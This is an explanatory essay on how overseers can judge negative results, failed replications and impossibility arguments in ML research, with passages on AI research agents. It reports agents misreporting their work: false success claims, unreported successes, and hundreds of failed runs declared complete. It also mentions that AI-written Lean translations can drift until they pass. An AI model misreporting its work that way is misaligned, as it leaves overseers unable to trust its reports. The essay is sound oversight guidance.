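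Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, measured how much this can matter by comparing two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. AdamW is the long-established choice, and Muon is newer. They tried 23 settings for each optimizer on each of four tasks. After this tuning, and with the same amount of training data, Muon's loss was lower than AdamW's by 3 to 4 percent on the two language models and 17 to 22 percent on the two image tasks.

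They then calculated what a less thorough team would have seen. With one setting picked at random, Muon's loss was on average 13.66 percent worse than with its best setting, compared with 7.52 percent for AdamW. If those averages held for the language models, a team that tried one setting of each would on average have seen Muon do 1 or 2 percent worse than AdamW, and might have dropped it. This is only a rough estimate, because the averages include the image tasks. With ten settings each, the gaps fell to 0.67 percent for Muon and 0.09 percent for AdamW, too small to hide Muon's advantage. The outcome also depended on the training budget. Muon's steps took longer in the implementation they tested, and AdamW won on the language models when both had the same training time.

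An overseer can ask how many search trials each method got, what ranges the team searched and which values worked best. If the best value lies at the edge of its range, the team probably stopped searching too early. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) is a good example of how to run the search. The researchers gave every optimizer the same number of trials, 50 or 100 depending on the task, at 20 percent of the full training budget. They then retrained each optimizer's best configuration at full budget with three seeds and reported only those results. Equal numbers of trials are still not perfectly fair, because a method with more settings needs more trials to cover them.

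AI agents have made this mistake too. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes two weeks in which OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code tried to speed up the training of a small language model, in about 10,000 runs. The agents did not always retune the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, when they tested a new optimizer. Codex also ended some runs before the planned drop in learning rate was complete, although much of the improvement can happen at that stage. Prime Intellect thinks the agents dropped promising directions too early, such as the related optimizers Shampoo and SOAP. Both agents' best recipes in the last round used SOAP on part of the network, but by then they could also draw on other people's public work with it, so this does not prove that their first version would have worked with better tuning.

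### Several failures with one cause

A team may report that a method failed in three separate tests. These results should lower the overseer's confidence in the method less if one fault could have caused all three failures.

Let *p* be the probability, before any test, that the method works, and let *w* be the power of each test. Assume that a method that doesn't work never passes. A working method fails *n* independent tests with probability *q* = (1 − *w*)ⁿ, and a method that doesn't work fails them with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method works after *n* failures is

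*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.8, three failures give *q* = 0.2³ = 0.008, and the probability falls to 0.0024 / 0.7024, or about 0.003.

Now suppose the shared code has probability *b* of containing a bug that makes every test fail. A working method then fails all *n* tests with probability *q* = *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *w*)ⁿ. If *b* is 0.3, *q* is 0.3056 for three tests, and three failures lower the probability that the method works only to 0.116.

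| Failed tests | Probability that the method works, no shared bug | With a 30% chance of a shared bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.116 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 0.114 |

After the second failure, further tests with the same code add almost no information, so it may be better to check for a bug directly with a positive control. If the bug would certainly make the control fail, a pass reduces *b* to zero, and the probability that the method works after three failures returns to 0.003. A weaker control helps less. If it would pass one time in five with the bug and always without it, a pass lowers *b* from 0.3 to 0.079, and the probability that the method works is 0.036.

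Poor tuning can also be a fault that both methods share. But an established method with good settings will pass the control however badly the team tuned the new one, so the new method's tuning still needs to be checked.

The assumption that a useless method never passes makes little difference after three failed tests. If a useless method had a 5 percent chance of passing each test by luck, the probability that the method works would be 0.004 without a possible bug and 0.127 with one. Over many tests, the assumption matters a great deal. A useless method would pass at least one of twenty tests about 64 percent of the time, so twenty failures in a row suggest that the set-up is broken. The probability that the method works then rises again, to 0.19.

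*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in police line-ups, among other cases. Witnesses often make mistakes, so perfect agreement among many of them may be a sign that the line-up steered them all to the suspect. If 1 percent of line-ups are biased in this way, and the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the line-up, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95 percent.

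### How research agents handled failed experiments

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a larger study of research agents that Prime Intellect ran in August 2026, shows how different models treat negative results. It covers 153 runs with 18 frontier models on the nanoGPT optimizer speedrun, in which agents use as few training steps as possible to bring a 124-million-parameter language model's loss (a measure of prediction error) down to 3.28. Agents may change the optimizer and related settings but not the model or the data. They started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, while the best human entry claimed 2,600. Each run had eight H200 processors and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than eight days.

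To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe with eight fixed seeds. A script that the agent could not change accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, a margin that would occur by luck alone about once in a thousand times. If the noise is roughly normal, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between runs. A comparison of two recipes with one run each then has a standard error of about 0.0018, so it reliably detects only differences of 0.005 or more, and many useful changes are probably smaller.

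Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, they also discovered that the same recipe with the same seed gives slightly different results each time, because the processors' calculations are not perfectly repeatable. Prime Intellect had deliberately left this out. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller differences with the same compute by comparing two recipes on a shared seed, although it still needs other seeds to check that the gain is general.

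Weaker models often dropped a whole family of methods after testing with one seed. They also treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad and discarded gains too small to set a record by themselves. Grok 4.5 dropped row normalization twice because of its own scaling bugs. Row normalization evens out the size of an update across the rows of a weight matrix, and both agents' recipes in the earlier study had included versions of it. A positive control on the update's scale might have caught the bugs.

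Stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. They also returned to old negative results after the recipe had changed. Opus 5 had given up on tuning β₂, which controls how long the size of past gradients affects the optimizer's updates, but it tried again under a new recipe and set a record. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. The first negative results may have been correct for the recipes the agents were using at the time, but they did not apply to the later recipes.

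In one of Kimi K3's runs, a small positive control exposed a bug in the agent's version of SOAP. That version had ended with a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for recipes based on Muon. Before deciding whether to drop SOAP, the agent tried its code on a simple quadratic function, which any sound optimizer should be able to minimise. After 400 steps, 79 percent of the initial error remained, compared with less than 1 percent for plain gradient descent. The agent found that SOAP's updates were almost at right angles to the gradient, because the code mishandled one of its running averages whenever it changed coordinates. The repaired version reached 3.57 in the full task, so the bug had caused about four-fifths of the gap. SOAP was still well behind, and the agent rejected it. That was reasonable for this implementation, but the result is a poor reason to reject SOAP in general, given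 its place in the best recipes from the earlier study.

Small tests can also mislead. DeepSeek V4 Pro built a simulation to screen a family of optimizers called PSGD, but the first version required a matrix of rank eight to equal a 16-by-16 identity matrix, which is impossible, so every candidate would have failed. The agent noticed and changed the target, but one candidate crashed the software, two others never ran, and the agent moved on to other ideas. Prime Intellect presents this as a sensible way to avoid an expensive run, and it may have been. But PSGD never had a full test, so the record supports only the conclusion that the agent did not get the simulation to work.

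Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* is weaker evidence about the ranking of models than about these habits. Two runs of the same model ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and 16 of the 18 gaps between neighbouring entries in the final results are no larger than that. Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 is much larger (2,726 steps against 2,920). Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, some for several days longer than others. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when every model had the same budget. The study also doesn't prove that measuring noise caused better results, because stronger models may simply be more likely to measure noise and to get better results.

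Negative results are also unusually easy to correct in the speedrun, because an agent gets a score after every run and can retest an abandoned idea with little effort. The TabPFN agent that Kirgis and colleagues studied had no such score when it claimed, after a few signals failed, that none could work. The speedrun agents also knew from the start that a better recipe existed, so they had reason to doubt any conclusion that they had run out of options. But the score covers only the recipes that an agent tries. Fable 5 finished 126 steps behind the human entry, and no one can tell from its score which of its abandoned ideas, if any, would have closed the gap.

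## Checking a failed replication

Some teams abandon a line of research because they could not replicate a success that someone else had reported. Unlike a null result on a new idea, a failed replication gives the overseer two conflicting results, and the overseer has to work out why they differ before concluding that the method does not work.

### Five explanations for one failure

A replication can fail because the original finding was false, or because the finding holds only under conditions that the second team did not have. The replication may also have differed from the original by accident, or been too small to detect the effect. Or the replicator, human or AI, may have lacked the skill for this kind of work. Different observations support each explanation.

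| Explanation | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|
| The original finding was false | The authors' own code, run with new seeds or fresh data, shows no effect |
| It holds only under other conditions | The effect returns when the replicator restores a named condition, and disappears when the authors remove it |
| The copy differed from the original | The authors' code shows the effect on the replicator's machines, and swapping in one part of the copy removes it |
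| The copy was too small | The copy's results are still compatible with an effect that the original could have detected |
| The replicator lacked skill | The replicator also fails on similar findings known to be true |

If the authors have released their code, running it is usually the easiest test. If the code no longer produces the published number, either the finding is doubtful or the software the code depends on has changed. If it does produce the number, the replicator can replace its data preparation, then its model, then its scoring with the replication's versions until the effect disappears, and then examine the last part replaced.

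A replication can differ from the original experiment even when the replicator follows the paper exactly. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The system retrieved code for 87 of them and reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or differences between the paper's description and the code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7 percent incorrect.

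Recovering the published number does not prove the finding. *Beyond the Text* (2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, reports that 33 code repositories reproduced their papers' numbers, but the code in eight of them did not match what the papers claimed.

Unknown conditions are the hardest explanation to rule out, because a defender of the original study can always suggest one. FORRT's *Discussion*, a chapter from a network that teaches reproducible research methods, points out that the same argument would cast doubt on every original study. The overseer can ask the defender to name the condition and predict what will happen when the replicator restores it.

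### Could the original study have seen the effect?

A replication that finds no significant effect may be too small to detect one. In *Small telescopes* (2015), Uri Simonsohn proposed a test of whether the new result rules out every effect that the original study had a reasonable chance of detecting. If somebody reports a planet after looking through a small telescope, and a larger one shows nothing that the small one could have picked up, the report loses its support. By convention, the smallest effect that counts as detectable is the one that the original study had 33 percent power to find.

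Suppose a paper reports that a new training method raises accuracy by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.8. A study has a one-in-three chance of a significant result when the true effect is 1.53 standard errors, which is 0.43 below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. Here, 1.53 standard errors is 1.22 points. This threshold depends on the original study's precision, not on the reported gain of 2 points.

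A second team uses 2.5 times as many runs, which lowers the standard error to 0.8/√2.5, or 0.51 points. If it finds a gain of 0.1 points, the largest gain compatible with its data is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.51, or about 0.93, which is below 1.22, so the replication has failed in Simonsohn's sense. If it finds a gain of 0.6 points, the result is still not significant, but the upper limit is 1.43. The original could have detected a gain of 1.43 points, so the replication is inconclusive.

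Even the first result is consistent with a true gain of half a point. The true gain now appears to be small, and the result shows that the original study was too imprecise to be good evidence for a gain of that size. If half a point would be worth having, the team does not yet have a good reason to stop.

Simonsohn's rule is that a replication should have 2.5 times the original sample. If the true effect is zero, a replication of that size has about an 80 percent chance of ruling out the detectable effect. FORRT's *Execution of Replications* recommends a 95 percent chance, which takes about 4.5 times the original sample. In this example, a replication with the same number of runs as the original would have only about a 45 percent chance, which is not enough.

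Many replicators choose a sample large enough to detect the published effect. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, explains why such samples are often too small. Journals mostly publish significant results, and overestimates are more likely to be significant. With 20 people per group and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, published estimates would average 0.78. If the original studies had 50 percent power, replications planned this way for 80 percent power would have about 51 percent.

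Checking whether the new result rules out the original's whole confidence interval can be impractical. FORRT gives the example of a correlation of −0.11 with an interval from −0.22 to −0.01, based on 793 people. A replication would need 108,218 participants to rule out a correlation of −0.01.

The small telescopes test needs a standard error for the original, but a machine learning paper based on one run per method has none. The overseer can estimate it from the replicator's runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71 points, and the threshold is 1.08 points. Error bars that reflect only the choice of test questions would make the threshold too low, so the replicator would have to rule out effects that the original could not have detected.

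The test also assumes that both studies examined the same effect. Simonsohn had used it on two studies that failed to replicate a well-known 1983 finding that good weather during an interview raised people's satisfaction with their lives. In *Rain & Happiness* (2015), he wrote that another researcher had since made a persuasive case for stating more explicitly how the two studies' designs differed from the original. A large, precise study of a different question can pass every statistical check and still provide little evidence about the original finding.

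### Testing the replicator on known findings

An overseer can measure a replicator's skill by setting it findings that are already known to be true or false. Let *r* be the share of true findings that the replicator recovers, and *f* the share of false ones that it wrongly confirms. If *p* is the probability that a new finding is true before the attempt, its probability after a failure is

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

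This is the same calculation as for a team's own failed tests, with *r* in place of power. The table starts from even odds and assumes that the replicator wrongly confirms 5 percent of false findings.

| True findings recovered | Probability the finding is true after a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 47% | 75% |
| 41% | 38% | 89% |
| 60% | 30% | 92% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

If a replicator that recovers 60 percent of true findings fails to replicate a finding, there is still a 30 percent chance that the finding is true, which may be too high to abandon a valuable idea. If the replicator recovers 95 percent, that chance is only 5 percent. The replicator's skill matters much less when interpreting a success. Even a poor replicator's success is good evidence if it rarely confirms false findings.

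The known findings should resemble the disputed one in field, cost and difficulty, and the replicator should not know which are true. A small set gives only a rough estimate. If a replicator recovers six of ten true findings, the 95 percent confidence interval for its actual recovery rate runs from about 26 to 88 percent. After a failed replication, the chance that the disputed finding is true could then be anywhere from 11 to 44 percent.

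An AI replicator may also have already seen the results it is trying to reproduce. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) warns that if an agent reads the source paper before starting work, its apparent replication may only repeat what it has read. This makes the agent look more skilled than it is, so its later failures on new findings look more informative than they are.

Replication results can't show how skilled a replicator is if nobody knows whether the papers are correct. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that the organisation SAI tried to reproduce the 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It completed 105, but reproduced more than 80 percent of a paper's claims in only eight cases. Many attempts failed because of missing files or broken software. Nobody knows how many of the claims it failed to reproduce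 are false, so the low rate could be due to the papers, the replicator or both.

In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes an event where 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine papers from the same conference. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. An overseer who had seen only one team's attempt would not have known about the conflict.

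### How well AI agents recover known results

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) provided an early measurement, using 19 successive improvements from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. The researchers had rerun the human records on their own machines and got almost the same times, so they knew the improvements worked there.

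An agent started from the previous record's code and had to match the next record. In some runs it also got hints, which could be pseudocode, a description in words or a short paper. The score was the fraction of the speed-up that it recovered,

(*t*₀ − *t*ₐ) / (*t*₀ − *t*₁),

where *t*₀ is the old record, *t*₁ the new one and *t*ₐ the agent's time. If the old record is 300 seconds and the new one 240, an agent that gets down to 276 seconds has recovered 24 of 60 seconds, or 40 percent.

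The four models tested, which included DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recovered on average no more than 20 percent of the speed-up without hints, and less than half with them. An agent that averages 40 percent may have recovered part of every speed-up rather than all of 40 percent of them. Later records tended to be harder to reproduce. These models are long out of date, and in Prime Intellect's August 2026 study, agents without internet access found substantial improvements to a related recipe.

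*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rediscover findings from 30 published studies of how language models behave. Each agent received the research question, the data and the measure of success, but not the experimental design or the conclusion. Another model then split the agent's conclusions into single claims and compared them with the published ones. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, recovered 48 percent of the published claims on average, and 52 percent of its own claims were correct. Most of these runs date from August 2025.

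The study's classification of errors is more useful today than its scores. Wang and colleagues traced each wrong or missing claim to one of 16 types of error in four stages: planning the research, writing the code, running the experiment and drawing the conclusion. Most errors arose in planning or in drawing conclusions. In one task, the original researchers tested for racial bias in medical predictions by removing every sign of race from clinical notes and then adding a single label. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues to the patient's race, so they had no baseline free of those clues. Two of them scored zero. The comparison would have been wrong even if their code had run perfectly, so an overseer should check the design as well as the logs.

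Such errors can look like evidence against the original. Depending on the agent, between 42 and 71 percent of the false claims contradicted the published finding. Results also varied widely between runs. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 out of 100 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is possible only if two runs scored 100 and one scored zero. An overseer who saw only the run that scored zero would have seen a confident report of failure, even though the same agent could reproduce the finding.

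Success rates are still low in more recent tests. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best agent reproduced 41 percent of the results when the original authors had released code, data and trained weights. The best rate fell to 27 percent when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15 percent when it had to write the code. Under the earlier assumptions, a finding that fails to replicate at these rates still has a 38, 43 or 47 percent chance of being true, respectively. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. Some of the published results may also be wrong, in which case the agents' rates on true findings would be higher.

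*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) removes most of that doubt, because experts first reproduced each of its 93 results in the software the agents would use. The tasks come from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. Ten configurations of frontier models, including GPT-6-Astra and Fable 5.1, attempted every task. The best one fully reproduced 13 results (14 percent), where "fully" means earning more than 90 percent of the available marks. Average marks ranged from 28 to 59 percent, so many runs partly reproduced a result.

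Missing a benchmark's threshold is different from finding no effect in a fair replication. Of the 400 attempts in *RECLAIM*, 76 ran the right experiment and missed the published number by more than the allowed margin. Most of the other failures had causes that an overseer could find in the logs, such as running the wrong experiment or measuring the wrong model. Setting those aside leaves 72 successes and 76 misses, so about half of the sound attempts succeeded. At that rate, a finding that had even odds of being true before an attempt would still have about a 35 percent chance after a failure. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell how many of the 76 misses came from agent error and how many from differences in seeds and hardware.

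In the logs of successful runs, agents that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before using much computing time on it. Skipping that check was the most common mistake, accounting for 63 runs. Failed runs used only 29 percent of their computing budget on average, so most of these agents could have continued.

An agent's own verdict is a poor substitute for reading the logs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 successful reproductions, but the study's automated auditor confirmed 27, so the agent failed to report at least eight of its successes. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43, and the auditor confirmed ten. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. If overseers rely on such messages, the rate of false confirmation could be far above 5 percent. For a finding with a 50 percent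 chance of being true, a success from a replicator that confirms 60 percent of true findings would raise that chance to 92 percent if the false confirmation rate were 5 percent, but only to 67 percent if it were 30 percent.

### Why a rate may not carry over

A benchmark rate is a reasonable starting point for a new problem, but it can be too high or too low. Benchmark designers choose findings that take little enough compute to test and are clear enough to score. Salunkhe and colleagues picked the experiment that needed the least compute to support each paper's central claim, and excluded anything over 96 hours on an H100 processor. A disputed finding may need a much larger run, or skills that the benchmark does not test.

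Rates also differ between fields. When Wang and colleagues tested three of their agents on ten tasks about computer vision and neural networks, the average score, which combines the recovery rate with the accuracy of the agents' claims, was below 25 out of 100. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that agents found papers on language models hardest to replicate and those on classical machine learning and statistics easiest. Recent papers were also harder, perhaps because the models had seen less about them in training and because the experiments needed more computing. Overseers most often have to judge new ideas, and the average rate may be too high for those. It could be too low for agents with a newer model or a larger budget.

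Having the same agent try to replicate a few known findings from the same field, with the same budget, gives better evidence of the rate *r* than a large benchmark of something else. If the overseer has no time for that, they can repeat the calculation with a low and a high value of *r*. If both values lead to the same decision, the exact rate doesn't matter.

### Several failures that are really one

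Overseers may be more willing to accept a failure when several replicators report it, but replicators that share code, data or a model family can all fail for the same reason. In *RECLAIM*, several of MiniMax-M2.7's failures occurred because software packages had no version for the processors in the researchers' cluster. Repeating those attempts on the same machines would have provided no further evidence about the papers.

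*PAPERBENCHX* shows how strong this dependence can be even among different models. Experts had reproduced all 93 results, but 71 of them were not fully reproduced by any of the ten configurations. The chance that all ten fail on a true finding of this kind is about 76 percent. If none of them ever confirmed a false finding, ten failures would lower the probability that a finding is true from 50 to 43 percent. A failure by the best configuration alone would lower it to 46 percent, so the other nine add very little.

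Another attempt is worth more if it changes whatever the earlier attempts had in common. For example, a human expert could replace an AI agent, or the original authors could supply their data. FORRT cites work by Boyce and colleagues, who found that repeating a failed replication did not change the outcome unless the new attempt fixed an obvious weakness.

### When only the inventors can make it work

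A team that needs a working tool may reasonably abandon a method that only its inventors can reproduce, even if the effect is real. Several failed attempts by competent people are good evidence that the method takes a long time to learn. If the team stops because of this, the record should give the learning time as the reason, and not a failure of the method.

The argument also depends on the skill being hard to pass on, and the evidence for this is mixed. FORRT describes a project in which original authors commented on plans for replicating ten psychological effects. Replications that followed the revised plans produced almost the same effect sizes as those that followed the earlier ones. But in an analysis of research on social priming (how subtle cues affect behaviour), the best predictor of a successful replication was having an original author on the team.

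Original authors may succeed more often than others because they know details that the paper leaves out, or because they make choices that favour their own finding. To tell these apart, an overseer can ask them to run the method on new data while someone else withholds the answers and scores the results. If they still succeed, they can then teach the method to one of the people who failed, which shows how hard it is to learn.

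Sharing code can make it unnecessary to rebuild a method from its description. The improvements in the nanoGPT speedrun included the Muon optimizer, which other researchers later showed to be useful for training much larger models. AI agents in 2025 struggled to rebuild such improvements from descriptions, but anyone with the right hardware could use them by running the published scripts.

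## Checking an impossibility argument

An overseer may need new runs to check a failed experiment or replication, but not to check an impossibility argument such as Wantzel's proof about compass-and-ruler constructions. For an impossibility argument, the overseer has to check both that the reasoning is sound and that the conclusion justifies the team's decision to stop.

### A contradiction that anyone can add up

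The easiest case is a certificate of infeasibility, a short object that lets a checker confirm that something is impossible without searching for a solution. Suppose a program must answer within 4 milliseconds. It has two steps that run one after the other, and one needs at least 3 ms and the other at least 2 ms. If the steps take *s* and *t* milliseconds, the design has to satisfy

*s* + *t* ≤ 4

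−*s* ≤ −3

−*t* ≤ −2.

Adding the three lines gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so we know without trying any designs that no values of *s* and *t* work.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that an impossible system of linear inequalities always has a certificate of this kind. Write the system as *Ax* ≤ *b*, where *x* lists the unknowns. It has no solution in real numbers exactly when there are multipliers λ, none of them negative, with λᵀ*A* = 0 and λᵀ*b* < 0. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results cancels the unknowns and leaves a false statement. Here all three multipliers are 1. In a design with hundreds of unknowns, a solver has to find the multipliers, but the overseer can check them by multiplying and adding.

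The certificate also shows what would have to change. The false statement is off by 1 ms, so the team must gain at least 1 ms in total by extending the deadline or shortening the two minimum times. When the multipliers are unequal, relaxing the constraint with the largest multiplier has the most effect. For example, if the second step runs twice and the deadline is 6 ms, the first inequality becomes *s* + 2*t* ≤ 6, and the multipliers are 1, 1 and 2. The contradiction is again 1 ms, but cutting the repeated step's minimum time by half a millisecond removes it. If a constraint such as a memory limit has a multiplier of zero, buying memory would not remove the contradiction. After any change, the team has to solve the system again, because another contradiction may remain.

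The overseer still has to check that the inequalities describe the design. The first line applies only if the steps run in sequence. If they can run at the same time, the program takes only as long as the slower step, 3 ms, which is under 4 ms. The certificate would then be correct about the inequalities but a poor reason to abandon the design.

### Proofs that a program can check

Many problems consist of yes-or-no choices. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, a formula contains variables that can be true or false and clauses that each require at least one of several conditions to hold. Values that meet every clause prove that the formula can be satisfied. To prove that it cannot, a solver can write out a series of clauses, each following from earlier ones, that ends in a contradiction. For example, "*a* or *b*" and "*a* or not *b*" together imply *a*, which contradicts a third clause,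 "not *a*".

Impossibility proofs can be very long. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, asked whether one can colour each whole number from 1 to *n* red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² are all the same colour. This is possible for *n* up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 onwards. Their proof of impossibility took up about 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

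Eigner, Süli and Hollós point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) that when a small trusted program checks such a proof, an error by the system that found it can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass. An overseer can therefore accept a proof that passes without trusting its source, even if the source is an AI agent with a strong incentive to close the line of research. When an argument cannot be written as such a proof, the overseer may need a more interactive test, such as having an opponent attack it.

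Proof assistants such as Lean extend this kind of checking to mathematics in general. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms. The formal theorem may still differ from the one the team stated in words.

Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim, which the researcher states, from the artefact, which is all that Lean checks. They report examples from Bastounis and colleagues in which the two differed. The Lean version of one estimate used *m* + 5 derivatives where the text had *m* + 4. In another example, replacing "odd" with "prime" in a definition produced a statement that Lean still accepted as well formed. If an AI system keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it, the translation can drift from the original claim in this way.

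One of Lean's conventions can make an infeasible target look feasible. Lean defines the greatest lower bound of an empty set of real numbers as 0, so if no method reaches a target, the formal "lowest cost of reaching it" is 0, and Lean will accept a proof that the cost is within budget. A mistaken definition can easily cause the opposite error. If it leaves a family of methods with no members, the statement "no member reaches the target" is true and has a one-line proof. To catch this, the overseer can ask for a proof that a familiar method belongs to the family, which works much like a positive control.

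Eigner and colleagues recommend fixing the wording of the claim before running any tool, translating the formal statement back into plain language, and changing one condition at a time to see whether the proof still passes. In the two-step example, a deadline of 6 ms leaves enough time for both steps, so a proof of impossibility must fail with that deadline, and if it still passes, it doesn't depend on the deadline at all.

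They tried part of this procedure on the claim that the largest value of *x*e^(−*x*), for *x* ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Their system treated "exactly 0.37" and "0.37 after rounding" as separate claims, and Lean's checks refuted the first and proved the second. The demonstration covered two short claims, and the same AI system wrote all the translations, so it could have repeated the same misreading in all of them. Bastounis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful. Somebody who knows why the team stopped has to compare the formal statement with that reason.

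### Matching a theorem to a decision

Most impossibility arguments that an overseer sees are written theorems, often from a paper about a slightly different problem. Suppose a team wants a language model to read very long documents. The model uses attention, which compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other, so a document of *n* tokens needs about *n*² comparisons, or a trillion for a million tokens. The team stops looking for a faster method because "theory rules out subquadratic attention". An algorithm is subquadratic in this sense if its running time grows no faster than *n*^(2 − *q*) for some fixed *q* above zero.

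Two papers seem to support this. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proves that attention takes time essentially quadratic in the number of tokens, *n*, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. The result covers exact computation and some approximations when the dimension of the token vectors grows faster than log *n*. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) extends the bound to dimensions proportional to log *n*, for entries of size about √log *n* and an error that shrinks like a power of 1/*n*.

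The team's decision depends on a much broader claim than the theorem, namely that no method gives good enough answers on the team's documents with fewer resources. The overseer can ask, for each of the theorem's conditions, what happens if the team drops it.

| Condition in the theorem | What the team could do without it |
|---|---|
| The algorithm must work on every possible input | Look for a method that is fast on real documents, even if some artificial input defeats it |
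| The error must be tiny | Accept a coarser approximation and measure how much the model's answers suffer |
| Entries can be as large as √log *n* | Keep the entries smaller, where Alman and Song give an almost linear algorithm |
| The dimension grows with *n* | Use a fixed dimension, for which subquadratic algorithms exist |
| The exponent must fall below 2 | Keep quadratic growth but make each comparison cheaper |
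| The output must be that of standard attention | Train a model with a different mechanism |

Each row corresponds to a common gap between hardness theorems and practical tasks. A worst-case bound can hold even if only some inputs are hard. Duman Keles and colleagues left open the questions of typical inputs and randomised algorithms. A bound on exact or nearly exact answers may not apply to a product that tolerates errors. An asymptotic bound describes how computation grows as *n* increases without limit, so a tenfold saving may still be possible at the sizes people use. FlashAttention, which many developers use, still compares every pair of tokens but handles memory far more efficiently.

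Dropping a condition does not always help much. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives an algorithm for a fixed dimension *d* whose running time grows roughly as *n*^(2 − 2/(*k* + 1)), where *k* is *d*/2 rounded down. This is close to linear for *d* = 2 or 3, and the exponent is 1.5 for *d* = 6 or 7. But language models commonly use 64 or more dimensions per attention head. At 64, the exponent is about 1.94, which reduces the running time for a million tokens by a factor of about 2.3 compared with quadratic growth. The factors this estimate leaves out could easily cancel that gain.

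Other theorems may also rule out an apparent way around a bound. Huang and Chen show that a coarse approximation, with an allowed error of 1/4, does not avoid the difficulty in Alman and Song's bound if entries can be much larger and another unproved assumption holds. The team could still use a coarse approximation on inputs with small entries. To decide whether that is realistic, it can measure the entries in its own model, which takes much less work than inventing an algorithm.

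### When the assumption turns out to be false

The attention bounds are conditional impossibility results, which prove that something is impossible if a further, unproved assumption holds. Here the assumption is SETH, which concerns how fast SAT can be solved. A formula with *n* variables has 2^*n* settings, and trying them all takes about 2^*n* steps. SETH is the assumption that no algorithm is much faster once the clauses may be long enough. That is, for every ε > 0 there is a clause length *k* for which the problem takes at least 2^((1 − ε)*n*) steps.

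The orthogonal vectors problem links SAT to attention. The problem is to decide whether two lists of *N* vectors of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each list, that never both have a 1 in the same position. *puzzling evidence* (2015), a post on a blog about complexity theory, explains how a fast algorithm for this problem would speed up SAT. The *n* variables of a formula are split into two halves, each with *N* = 2^(*n*/2) settings. Each setting becomes a vector with one position per clause, containing 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors have no 1 in the same position. An algorithm that found such a pair in *N*^(2 − ε) steps would therefore solve SAT in about 2^(*n* − ε*n*/2) steps, which would contradict SETH.

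Duman Keles and colleagues complete the argument by converting lists of vectors into inputs for attention. In the simplest version, they scale the vectors so that one matching pair contributes more to the output than all the other pairs together. The output then shows whether a match exists, so a fast algorithm for attention would give a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors, and therefore for SAT.

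In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found faster algorithms for SAT that refuted both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which SAT with three conditions per clause takes exponential time. The algorithms run in 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps for any fixed clause length, as MIT Hardness Group, Brunner and colleagues explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026). The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed share of *n*.

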